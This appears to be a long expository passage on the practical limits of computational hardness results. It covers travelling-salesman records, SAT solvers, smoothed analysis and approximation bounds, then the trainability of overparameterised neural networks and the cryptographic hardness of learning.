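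People often think NP-hardness proofs rule out more than they do. The travelling-salesman problem (TSP), which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard. Yet the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* announces the best route between that many bars, with a proof that no other order of stops would save even one second of estimated walking time. It quotes a Washington Post report that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That figure is about right for a laptop that checks 800 million routes a second, since 22 cities allow 21!/2, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁹, round trips. But no theorem shows that every method must check them all. William Cook points out in *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem* that P ≠ NP would rule out good performance only as the number of cities goes to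 infinity.

The theorem therefore has four conditions. The algorithm must handle every instance, give exact answers, and guarantee them, and we judge its running time as instances grow without limit. Dropping a condition can make a problem manageable, although for some problems it hardly helps.

### Not every instance

A satisfiability (SAT) formula is usually a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and a solver looks for true-or-false values of the variables that make every clause true. A million variables have 2^1,000,000 possible settings, yet *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) describes formulas with millions of variables and clauses as routine for modern solvers. These formulas come from tasks such as checking chip designs, analysing software and planning.

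These solvers learn from dead ends. Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not A or B" and "not A or not B". If the solver tries A = true, the clauses force B to be both true and false. The solver then adds the clause "not A" and never tries A = true again. This rules out half of all the settings, however many other variables there are.

Nobody can say exactly which formulas are easy. The variables in industrial formulas tend to form loosely connected clusters, and several studies found that solvers are faster when this clustering is strong. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proved that SAT is still NP-hard for strongly clustered formulas. Singh and colleagues instead propose that some formulas are easy because they split into a sequence of pieces, which a solver can work through one at a time while carrying forward only a short summary.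 They proved that an idealized solver can handle formulas with this structure in polynomial time, and that the structure occurs in the formulas for checking that floating-point addition gives the same result in either order.

The number of variables in a formula poorly predicts how hard it is to solve. According to *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017), formulas crafted as tests are often very hard for solvers despite being much smaller than industrial ones. A classic example is a formula that encodes the false claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole. A person can refute it by counting, but the kind of reasoning these solvers use needs exponentially many steps.

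The simplex method is also very slow in the worst case. It solves linear programs, which are problems of maximizing or minimizing a linear quantity, such as profit, under linear constraints. The constraints enclose a region with flat sides, and the method moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the quantity. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built distorted cubes on which the method visits every corner. With 50 variables, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, corners. On real problems, the number of steps is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints. Linear programming is not NP-hard, so this example shows only that typical cases can be much easier than the worst one.

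Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the gap in 2001 with smoothed analysis. An adversary picks an input x, and then every number in it changes by a small random amount. If T is the running time, g is random noise and σ is the size of the noise, the smoothed running time is

the maximum, over all x, of the average of T(x + σg).

When σ = 0, this is the ordinary worst case. Spielman and Teng proved that, for one version of the simplex method, the smoothed running time is at most polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and 1/σ. The bad cases are so isolated that small random errors in the input almost always move it away from them, and real data contain such errors.

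René Beier and Berthold Vöcking later showed that noise makes it easy to solve the knapsack problem, the NP-hard task of choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit. Under standard assumptions, their result also implies that noise in the distances does not make the travelling-salesman problem easy.

### Approximate answers

A delivery company can usually accept a route that is slightly too long. One large test case has 1,904,711 places around the world and uses approximate straight-line distances over the Earth's surface. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, the best known tour is 7,515,755,912 metres long. Yuichi Nagata found it in October 2025, beating the 2021 record by 44 metres. Nobody knows whether it is the shortest, but it is at most 0.0471% too long, because a 2007 computation showed that every tour is at least 7,512,218,268 metres long.

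Such lower bounds come from an easier problem, which the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes. A program gives each link between two cities a value from 0 to 1, instead of deciding whether the tour uses it. The values at each city must add up to 2, because a tour arrives once and leaves once. The values on the links between any group of cities and the rest must add up to at least 2, because a tour has to enter and leave the group. Linear programming finds the values that minimize the total length, with each link's length multiplied by its value. Every real tour satisfies these rules, so this minimum cannot exceed the length of the shortest tour. Adding more rules that every tour satisfies can raise the bound.

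*Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2018) explains that how close to the shortest tour a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to get depends on the distances. For cities on a flat map, some polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within any fixed margin of error above zero. If the only requirement is that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within a factor of 123/122 of the shortest, or about 0.8% too long, unless P = NP. The world tour is much closer to the shortest than that, but it covers a single list of cities, and the theorem only rules out a guarantee for every list.

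With arbitrary distances, no such algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor. Suppose some pairs of n towns have a road between them. We set the distance to 1 for these pairs and to a million times n for the others. A tour that uses only roads has length n, and any other tour is more than a million times as long. An algorithm that always came within a factor of a million would therefore determine whether a tour by road exists, which is an NP-complete problem. The same reasoning shows why the loss of a network is hard to approximate when a perfect fit exists.

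### Answers without a guarantee

Finding the best answer can take far less work than proving that it is the best. Keld Helsgaun, who wrote a leading search program for the TSP, received the distances between the Korean bars in December 2024. An hour later he had a tour 0.09% longer than the shortest, and the next day he had the shortest. Proving that it was the shortest took three months and about 44 years of processor time, according to the University of Waterloo.

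Helsgaun's program comes with no guarantee for any instance. A randomized algorithm that must still be right with high probability on every instance gives up much less. Few theorists expect such algorithms to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, though *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists randomized algorithms among the ways around complexity barriers.

Researchers who predict protein structures do without exact answers and guarantees, and they also avoid the worst instances. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a simplified model, the chain is a string of two kinds of beads on a grid, and the task is to fold it so that as many water-repelling beads as possible touch each other. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that this task is NP-complete on a cubic grid. Yet in a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted real protein structures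 with a median backbone error of about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom.

AlphaFold does not solve the grid problem quickly, and that problem is still NP-complete. It is a neural network that learned from protein structures measured in laboratories, and it compares each new protein with related ones. Its inputs are unlikely to be worst cases, because evolution favours proteins that fold reliably. A chain whose best shape was extremely hard to find would probably not fold into it inside a cell either. AlphaFold estimates its confidence but does not prove that its predictions are correct, and it is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. It doesn't explain how a chain reaches its final shape, and many proteins have regions with no fixed shape to predict.

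### Finite sizes

An algorithm whose running time grows more slowly can still be slower at the problem sizes people need to solve. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but the simplex method is much faster in practice despite its exponential worst case. Likewise, the running time of OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 grows more slowly than that of earlier methods, but the algorithm has no practical use.

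Exact solvers for the traveling salesman problem (TSP) have also improved, though they still don't run in polynomial time. The largest nontrivial instance solved grew from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900 points in 2006, according to the University of Waterloo. The 2006 instance came from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) reports that the computation took over 136 years of processor time and that checking the resulting proof took another 569 hours.

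More recent computations show that larger instances do not always take longer:

| Tour | Year solved | Approximate processor time |
|---|---|---|
| 49,603 historic sites in the US | 2016 | 231 years |
| 49,687 pubs in the UK | 2018 | 250 years |
| 57,912 monuments in the Netherlands | 2021 | 97 years |
| 40,426 shops in Japan | 2024 | 43 years |
| 81,998 bars in South Korea | 2025 | 44 years |

The Waterloo team changed its methods before the Korean computation, but cautions that it may simply have been lucky with that instance.

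Some tiny instances are much harder. Concorde, the program behind these proofs, solves 1,000 cities in about ten minutes on a laptop, according to *Leveraging Structural Constraints for Diffusion-based Neural TSP Solvers* (2026). But *Lower Bounds on the Integrality Ratio of the Subtour LP* (Zhong, 2021) constructs a 52-city instance that takes Concorde more than two days. Zhong was looking for instances whose shortest tour is much longer than the lower bound from linear programming, which gives Concorde a poor starting bound. The exponential worst case is therefore a practical problem even at 52 cities, if someone chooses the distances to make the instance hard.

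### Problems that stay hard

For some problems, accepting an approximate answer helps very little. Suppose we want to satisfy as many clauses of a 3-SAT formula as possible. Setting each variable by a coin flip satisfies seven-eighths of them on average, because a clause with three different variables fails only if all three flips go wrong. Johan Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction above seven-eighths unless P = NP, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

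Randomly generated formulas can also be hard to solve. A 3-SAT formula with randomly chosen clauses almost always has a solution when there are few clauses per variable and almost never has one when there are many. The change comes at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and Singh and colleagues note that solvers' running times peak near this threshold. Survey propagation, a method from statistical physics, can find solutions to formulas with a million variables at 4.2 clauses per variable, but it cannot prove that a formula has no solution.

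For today's main solvers, part of this difficulty has been proven without assuming P ≠ NP. When such a solver reports that a formula has no solution, the clauses it has learned form a proof in a system called resolution. *Scale-Free Random SAT Instances* (2017) notes that a large share of formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs. A solver that used a different proof system might still find shorter proofs.

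Cipher designers want problems that are hard for almost every key. AES-128, a widely used cipher, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who has a message in both plain and encrypted form can check a guess immediately, but trying every key at 10¹⁸ guesses a second would take about 10¹³ years. In over two decades of study, researchers have published no attack on the full cipher that is much faster. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory is of no practical use for judging the limits of AI, but it also predicts that some ciphers will resist even a superintelligence. *Complexity no Bar to AI* responds to this kind of example by pointing out that spies can steal keys or tamper with hardware instead. Those methods may get them the message, but they don't make the cipher itself any easier to break.

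P ≠ NP is not enough to guarantee that ciphers are secure. It means only that every efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, and those could be so rare that a random key almost never produces one. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo named a hypothetical world Heuristica, in which P ≠ NP but problems in NP are easy on average. Nobody has proved that we don't live in it. Cryptographers therefore make a stronger assumption, that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can reverse them for more than a tiny share of random inputs. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse.

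An NP-hardness proof for training is weak evidence about typical networks and data, because it concerns only the worst case. Showing that typical cases are hard requires a stronger assumption and its own proof. Relying on NP-hardness alone has already failed in cryptography. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. To make decryption possible, they had to use lists with a hidden structure, and in 1982 Adi Shamir used that structure to break the basic version in polynomial time.

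### Could training one network use up the world's energy?

In December 2021, Basic Algorithms Research Copenhagen (BARC), a University of Copenhagen research centre, announced the proof by Abrahamsen and colleagues that training is ∃ℝ-complete. BARC's *Training neural networks can drain the world of all power* (2021) claimed that it is straightforward to construct a network of modest size that is very hard to train, and that known algorithms could easily use the world's entire energy production for many years without reaching the optimum.

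A rough calculation makes this plausible. The world uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules of energy a year, and a modern AI chip performs roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so a year's energy could power about 6 × 10³² operations. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ operations would exceed this at n = 110, and a thousand years of energy would only raise the limit to about 120. The usual exact methods for systems of polynomial equations and inequalities can be much slower, with a worst-case running time that grows roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of unknowns. BARC puts the practical limit at eight unknowns, and even a small network has more weights than that.

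But we could make the same claim about the traveling salesman problem. With 32 cities there are about 4 × 10³³ tours, and checking them one by one would use more than a year of the world's energy, even at one operation per tour. Yet the solver Concorde typically solves problems with thirty times as many cities in minutes. The size of an exhaustive search doesn't determine how much work the best method needs, and ∃ℝ-completeness doesn't imply an energy figure either. The Copenhagen claim applies to currently known algorithms that must reach the exact optimum on specially constructed networks and examples.

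Companies don't train networks this way. GPT-3's training run took about 3 × 10²³ operations, one two-billionth of the yearly budget above, and ended after a planned amount of text, whether or not better weights existed. The lowest possible loss on the training examples may not even be desirable, because that loss is only a stand-in for performance on new examples, and minimizing it can make a network memorize errors in the training data. Engineers therefore often stop training when the loss on a separate set of examples stops falling.

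BARC also said that training has to stop before the optimum, and asked how long it is responsible to continue. That is a reasonable question about energy use, but the answer depends on how much energy each further improvement takes and what the improvement is worth, and neither can be derived from the theorem.

### Questions to ask before applying a hardness result to AI

- **Is this the problem that developers need to solve?** A proof about finding the best weights for a prescribed network may not apply if they can choose a larger network or a different kind of program.
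- **Which quantities grow in the proof?** If the hard cases need the number of inputs to grow, they don't show that problems with two inputs are hard. We also need to know whether the hard cases appear at sizes that matter.
- **Where do the hard instances come from?** Instances from a reduction may never occur in real data. Hardness for random instances is more worrying, provided that the random distribution resembles the data.
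- **How good does the answer have to be?** Some problems are easy to approximate and others are not, so a proof about exact answers doesn't settle the matter.
- **Does anyone need a guarantee?** Developers can test a trained network on new examples without knowing whether its weights are optimal. A proof of safety for every possible input is a much stronger demand.
- **What does the proof assume?** P ≠ NP is a weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions, and some results depend on hypotheses that now look false.
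- **Would the result also apply to people?** If a theorem seems to show that no physical system can do something people already do, it must be about a harder task than the one they perform.

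## Why can gradient descent fit large networks?

The hardness proofs specify a network with barely enough neurons for its examples. In Froese and Hertrich's reduction, the four ReLUs of each levee must fit more than 30 examples. Developers can avoid this difficulty by using more neurons, and with enough extra ones, an algorithm can find a perfect fit without searching. Researchers call a network overparameterised if it has more weights than it needs to fit its training examples exactly.

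### Writing down a perfect fit

Suppose a network with one input should output 1 for the input 0, 3 for the input 1, and 2 for the input 2. Straight lines through the points (0,1), (1,3) and (2,2) rise with slope 2 and then fall with slope −1. We can build this graph from left to right:

f(x) = 1 + 2 · max(0, x) − 3 · max(0, x − 1)

The constant 1 fits the first example. The first ReLU adds a slope of 2 from x = 0 onwards, so the output reaches 3 at x = 1. There the slope has to change from 2 to −1, so the second ReLU gets the weight −3, and the output at x = 2 is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. Each ReLU outputs zero to the left of its starting point, so it fits one new example without changing the output for the earlier ones. For n examples with different inputs, this method needs n − 1 hidden neurons and a constant, and it takes little more computation than sorting the examples.

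The recipe still works when each example has many inputs. We can pick a random direction and use each example's position along it, since two different examples almost never land in the same place. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs. The search becomes hard only when there are too few neurons to give each example its own, because one crease must then help fit several examples at once.

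Boob and colleagues studied networks in which one hidden layer of ReLUs feeds a single output ReLU. They found that training is NP-hard with two hidden ReLUs, but that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm finds a perfect fit when there are as many hidden ReLUs as training examples.

*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) describes a second method, which is closer to ordinary training. It gives the hidden neurons random weights and trains only the output weights. If there are at least as many hidden neurons as examples, some choice of output weights almost always fits every example, and finding it is a convex problem, which is easy to solve. Livni and colleagues warned that networks this large would overfit, meaning they would fit the training examples but predict new ones badly.

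They also tried networks that were less oversized. They generated data with a random network of 60 hidden ReLUs, then trained new networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden ReLUs on that data. Gradient descent converged much faster in the larger networks.

### Networks that memorized random labels

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues tested how much ordinary image-recognition networks could memorize. They used CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. The labels then had nothing to do with the pictures. They trained the networks with the same settings as before:

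| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

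Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network matched 95.2% of the random labels without retuning. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit images of pure noise, and the small Inception network began to fit these sooner than real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggested that noise images may be easier to tell apart than real images of the same kind of object.

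The network with one hidden layer is especially relevant to the hardness theorems because it had only about one hidden neuron for every hundred images. The NP-hardness proofs cover networks with fewer hidden neurons than examples, and neither of the recipes above applies to this one. Gradient descent still fit the images almost perfectly. Each hidden neuron had 2,352 inputs, so the network had about 24 weights per image, and the images were not constructed to be a worst case.

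The experiment also undermined two standard explanations of why trained networks predict well: that they are too simple to memorize their data, and that regularization (techniques such as penalties on large weights) stops them from memorizing it. The small Inception network could memorize random labels, and with true labels it still reached 85.8% accuracy on new images without penalties or artificially varied training images, compared with 89.1% with both. Zhang and colleagues concluded that whatever makes fitting easy must differ from whatever makes networks predict well, because fitting was also easy when random labels made prediction impossible.

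Researchers are still discussing that puzzle. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) examines why a perfect fit to the data can be harmless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the experiment shows that an explanation based only on the architecture is usually too weak, and that theorists must also consider the data, the training method and the weights it finds. The experiment does not show that deep networks fail to generalize.

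### What gradient descent guarantees in general

Gradient descent may not find a perfect fit even when one exists. For an arbitrary smooth loss, it is guaranteed only to reach a point where the slope is close to zero.

Let g be the steepness of the loss, which combines the slopes for all the weights, and let L be a limit on how fast the slopes can change as the weights move. With a step size of 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least g²/(2L). The loss cannot fall below zero. If it starts at ℓ, gradient descent therefore reaches a point with steepness at most ε within

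2Lℓ / ε² steps.

With L = 10 and ℓ = 1, this is 200,000 steps for ε = 0.01 and 20 million for ε = 0.001. The number of steps is polynomial in 1/ε. However, the final loss may be high, as it was when the three-neuron network in the first section got stuck. ReLU networks also have kinks in their loss, so this argument does not apply to them directly.

Each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the bound by 100, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of digits. In 2021, John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani gave evidence that no method can avoid such growth in general, even for smooth functions of two variables on a square. The task they studied is to find a point where gradient descent would stop, to an accuracy given as a number of digits.

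Such a point always exists, so there is no yes-or-no question to answer. Theorists instead classify problems of this kind by the reason a solution must exist:

- In the class PLS, a solution exists because a search that keeps improving must eventually stop.
- In the class PPAD, a solution exists because a path that starts somewhere in a finite network of one-way links must also end somewhere. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player gains by leaving alone, is the best-known example.

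Fearnley and colleagues proved that the gradient descent problem is as hard as any problem that belongs to both PPAD and PLS. It followed that CLS, a class defined earlier for continuous local search, equals PPAD ∩ PLS. Most experts believe that this class contains problems without polynomial-time algorithms. But its problems cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which would mean that every "no" answer to an NP problem also has a short proof, and few theorists expect that.

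This result has little bearing on actual training. It concerns worst-case smooth functions, not the losses of typical networks, and training doesn't require a slope that is zero to 50 decimal places. It matters much more whether gradient descent reaches a point with low loss.

### Bad local minima

At a local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Theorists call it bad if weights further away would give a lower loss. Livni and colleagues note that even a single neuron can have exponentially many bad local minima.

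Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir showed in 2018 that bad local minima also appear under favourable conditions. They took random inputs labelled by a network of k ReLUs and considered training a second network of the same size, so a perfect fit existed. With the help of a computer, they proved that such minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. In their experiments, gradient descent often ended in one, and more often as k grew. Giving the second network slightly more neurons made this much rarer.

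The three-neuron network shows one way extra neurons help. It got stuck because neither hidden neuron responded to the input −1. If each hidden weight starts with a random sign, the chance that no hidden neuron responds to one of the two examples is 1 in 2 with two hidden neurons and about 1 in 500,000 with 20.

### The convergence theorems

In October 2018, Du, Zhai and colleagues turned the idea that extra neurons help into a theorem in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLUs with random starting weights. The output weights are randomly set to +1 or −1 and then stay fixed, and the network divides its output by √m. All input vectors have length 1, and no two are parallel.

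Du and colleagues follow the predictions instead of the weights. When gradient descent changes the weights to correct the prediction for example j, the prediction for example i also changes. The strength of this effect is

Hᵢⱼ = (xᵢ · xⱼ) × (the share of hidden neurons that are on for both examples),

where xᵢ · xⱼ is the inner product of the two inputs, which is larger for more similar inputs. If the steps are very small, prediction i changes at a rate equal to the sum of Hᵢⱼ times the error on example j, over all j.

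Suppose two examples have input vectors 60 degrees apart. Their inner product is 1/2, and about a third of random neurons are on for both, so H₁₂ = 1/6. H₁₁ and H₂₂ are both 1/2. The sum of the two errors then shrinks at the rate 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and their difference at the rate 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. At an angle of 10 degrees, the slower rate falls to 0.035, so the network takes longer to learn different labels for nearly identical inputs. With n examples, the slowest rate is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of all the Hᵢⱼ, and every error shrinks to zero if that eigenvalue stays positive.

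The rest of the proof shows that the table's smallest eigenvalue stays above zero. At the start, a wide network's table is close to the average over all random weights. Du and colleagues proved that the smallest eigenvalue of this average, λ₀, is positive if no two inputs are parallel. The table can change only if the weights move enough to switch neurons on or off for some examples. Because the network divides its output by √m, the slope for each hidden neuron shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Each neuron in a wide network therefore moves very little, although all m small movements together change the output enough to fit the data. Few neurons switch, the table barely changes, and the errors shrink toward zero before any neuron has moved far. The squared error after time t is at most e^(−λ₀t) times its starting value.

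Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, had already described a similar table for networks of any depth. To compare two inputs, they take the slope of the output with respect to each weight, multiply each slope for one input by the matching slope for the other, and add up the products. This sum, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much correcting one prediction changes the other. In the stuck three-neuron network, the kernel of the input −1 with itself is zero, so training cannot correct the prediction for that input. They proved that, as the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the random starting weights and stays constant during training.

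Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved that gradient descent converges for deep ReLU networks of finite width. The required width and number of steps are polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and 1/δ, where δ is the smallest distance between two inputs. Their theorem also covers convolutional and residual networks, and training on a few random examples at a time. They showed that the loss is almost convex in a region around the random starting weights, and that gradient descent can reach a perfect fit without leaving this region.

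These theorems do not contradict the NP-hardness results, because they apply only to networks with far more neurons than examples.

### How wide the networks must be

The widths in the first theorems are enormous. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, called the earlier conditions unrealistic and reduced them. This table shows only how the required width depends on the number of examples n, ignoring constants and all other factors:

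| Theorem | Hidden layers | Width grows as | Width for 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One | n⁶ | about 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Any number | n²⁴ | about 6 × 10¹¹² |
| Zou and Gu | Any number | n⁸ | about 4 × 10³⁷ |

The first row understates the bound, because Du and colleagues also divide by λ₀⁴, and λ₀ may shrink as n grows. Zou and Gu calculate that this turns n⁶ into n¹⁴ in the worst case. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues used 512 hidden neurons to fit 50,000 random labels almost perfectly.

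The theorems show that these widths are sufficient but don't establish that they are necessary. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that their polynomials might not apply directly in practice, and attributed most of the polynomials' size to a worst-case treatment of the kinks in ReLU.

Later proofs work for much smaller networks. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) describes a result that requires more than n² weights, where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, that is 2.5 billion weights. According to *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (2019), a width that grows only as a power of log n is enough for networks with one hidden layer if the data are well separated. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) proved that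 gradient descent reaches zero loss in deep networks with roughly as many weights as examples, which is close to the minimum. But the proof relies on carefully chosen starting weights, so it doesn't cover the way engineers usually train networks.

These theorems do not cover large language models, for a different reason. GPT-3, for example, had fewer weights than training tokens. A perfect fit may not exist, because the same words can continue in different ways in different documents. The evidence that gradient descent reaches a low loss in such models comes instead from measurements of real training runs.

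### Do these networks learn features?

If no weight moves far from its starting value, the network's output is approximately its starting output plus, for each weight, the change in that weight times the output's initial slope with respect to it. These slopes act as features, the properties of an input that the prediction depends on. The random starting weights determine the features, and training changes only how much each one counts. Researchers call this lazy training. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, objects that such networks behave essentially like linear models and do not meaningfully learn features, whereas the internal representations of practical networks change during training.

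Fixed features can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues fitted the CIFAR-10 training labels exactly with a standard kernel method, which compares images by a fixed measure of similarity. It misclassified 46% of new images when it used the raw pixels, and 17% when the images first passed through 32,000 random, untrained filters. The small Inception network, which learned its filters, misclassified 14% without regularization. On this benchmark, most of the improvement over raw pixels came from the design of the filters rather than from training them.

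But learned features have a provable advantage on some problems. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that three-layer residual networks can efficiently learn certain functions that no kernel method can learn as well. A theory of lazy training cannot explain this advantage, so it leaves out part of what makes neural networks useful.

Mean-field theory treats the hidden neurons as a cloud of particles and describes how the cloud moves during training. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) explains that this approach gives global convergence for networks with one hidden layer while allowing feature learning. The classic mean-field results concern the limit of infinitely many neurons. For finite networks, *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) reports that a general theory is still elusive unless one assumes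 lazy training, a favourable starting point or a special structure.

Wang's own theorem covers more realistic networks, including a common type of transformer, the architecture behind large language models. It requires smooth activation functions, so it excludes ReLU. The theorem shows that, from almost every starting point, gradient descent with ordinary step sizes gets close to a point where the slope is zero. The weights don't have to stay near their starting values, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches a global minimum. Under the same conditions, Wang also proves that every zero-slope point outside an exceptional set is a global minimum. Random starting weights will almost certainly fall outside this set, but training might still lead towards a point inside it.

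### Many perfect fits, different predictions

The network that fits (0,1), (1,3) and (2,2) predicts 2.5 for the input 1.5. We can add three more ReLUs to it:

200 · max(0, x − 1) − 400 · max(0, x − 1.5) + 200 · max(0, x − 2)

This sum is zero everywhere except between 1 and 2, where it forms a spike of height 100. The larger network still fits all three examples perfectly, but it now predicts 102.5 for the input 1.5. Both networks have a loss of zero, so we cannot use the loss to determine which one predicts better.

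Which perfect fit we get depends on the training method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to reach some solutions rather than others. We know this bias exactly for linear models with more weights than examples. If all the weights start at zero, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Such a bias can work well. Zhang and colleagues fitted the labels of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits exactly by solving one large system of linear equations, which took less than three minutes on a workstation. The fitted model misclassified only 1.2% of new digits. An exact fit with as many adjustable numbers as examples can therefore still predict well, though Livni and colleagues' warning might suggest otherwise. But small weights don't explain the accuracy, because when Zhang and colleagues first processed the images with a standard filter,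 the error fell to 0.6% even though the size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) rose from about 220 to 390.

Overparameterisation thus makes the training data easy to fit, but predicting new data can still be hard. If the labels are random, no method can predict new labels better than guessing, because there is no rule to find. Even when a rule generated the labels, a network can memorise the examples without learning the rule, and some rules may take too long for any algorithm to find.

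## Which learning problems stay hard for every network and algorithm?

The NP-hardness theorems concern proper learning, in which the learner must return weights for a prescribed network. An improper learner may return any program that predicts well, such as a much larger network or something that isn't a network at all. Developers are improper learners because they use whatever architecture works. Proving that improper learning is hard is a stronger result, because it means that no efficient method predicts well, whatever program it returns.

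In the standard definition, the learner receives random examples labelled by an unknown function from a stated class, such as all networks of a certain size. With high probability, it must return a program whose error on new examples from the same source is at most ε. The learner and the program it returns must both run in time polynomial in the size of the input and 1/ε. The learner must succeed for every function in the class, so a class is hard to learn if it contains a hard family of functions.

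The freedom to return a different kind of program can matter a great deal. Take rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)", with any number of variables in each bracket. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), cite a proof that learning such rules is NP-hard if the learner must return a rule of the same form. But the rule above is equivalent to

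(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D).

An improper learner can start with every condition of the form "A or B," where A and B are each a variable or its negation. For 100 variables, that is about 20,000 conditions. It then deletes each condition that some positive example violates. It never deletes a condition of the true rule, so the learned rule never accepts an example that the true rule rejects. With enough training examples, it also rarely rejects an example that the true rule accepts.

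Froese and Hertrich note that hardness of training a neural network implies hardness of proper learning when the data may come from any distribution, but that improper learning can often avoid the difficulty. In Blum and Rivest's reduction, for example, we could read the solution to the set-splitting problem from the network's weights, but an arbitrary program that predicts well need not contain that solution in a readable form. In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) consider it unlikely that anyone will prove improper learning hard from standard complexity assumptions without a dramatic breakthrough. All known proofs that cover every algorithm instead assume that some cipher is secure or that some problem is hard on average.

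### A learner that would break a cipher

In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages and keeps the method for decrypting them secret. In a toy version of the RSA cipher, she publishes the numbers 33 and 3. To send her the message 4, Bob computes 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. Alice recovers the 4 by raising 31 to the power of 7 and taking the remainder after division by 33. She worked out the 7 from the factors of 33, which are 3 and 11. Anyone can factor 33, but nobody has published an efficient method for ordinary computers to factor the numbers of several hundred digits that real RSA keys use.

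Kearns and Valiant treat the eavesdropper, Eve, as a learning algorithm. She can encrypt as many messages as she wants, which gives her pairs of ciphertext and message such as (8, 2), (31, 4) and (26, 5). These pairs are labelled examples of the decryption function. If an efficient learner could use them to predict the message for a new ciphertext, Eve could read Bob's messages. Alice computes the decryption function quickly with her key, so a small program represents it. The examples determine the function, but Eve can't find that program efficiently if the cipher is secure.

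Kearns and Valiant used this argument to prove that several classes of functions are hard to learn, including threshold circuits with a constant number of layers, which they regard as simplified neural networks. To make decryption possible in so few layers, they included the ciphertext's successive squares in each input. Even a learner that did slightly better than guessing would break RSA, factor certain large numbers called Blum integers, and recognize squares in modular arithmetic. In these proofs, the learner must handle every input distribution, and the hard one consists of encrypted messages.

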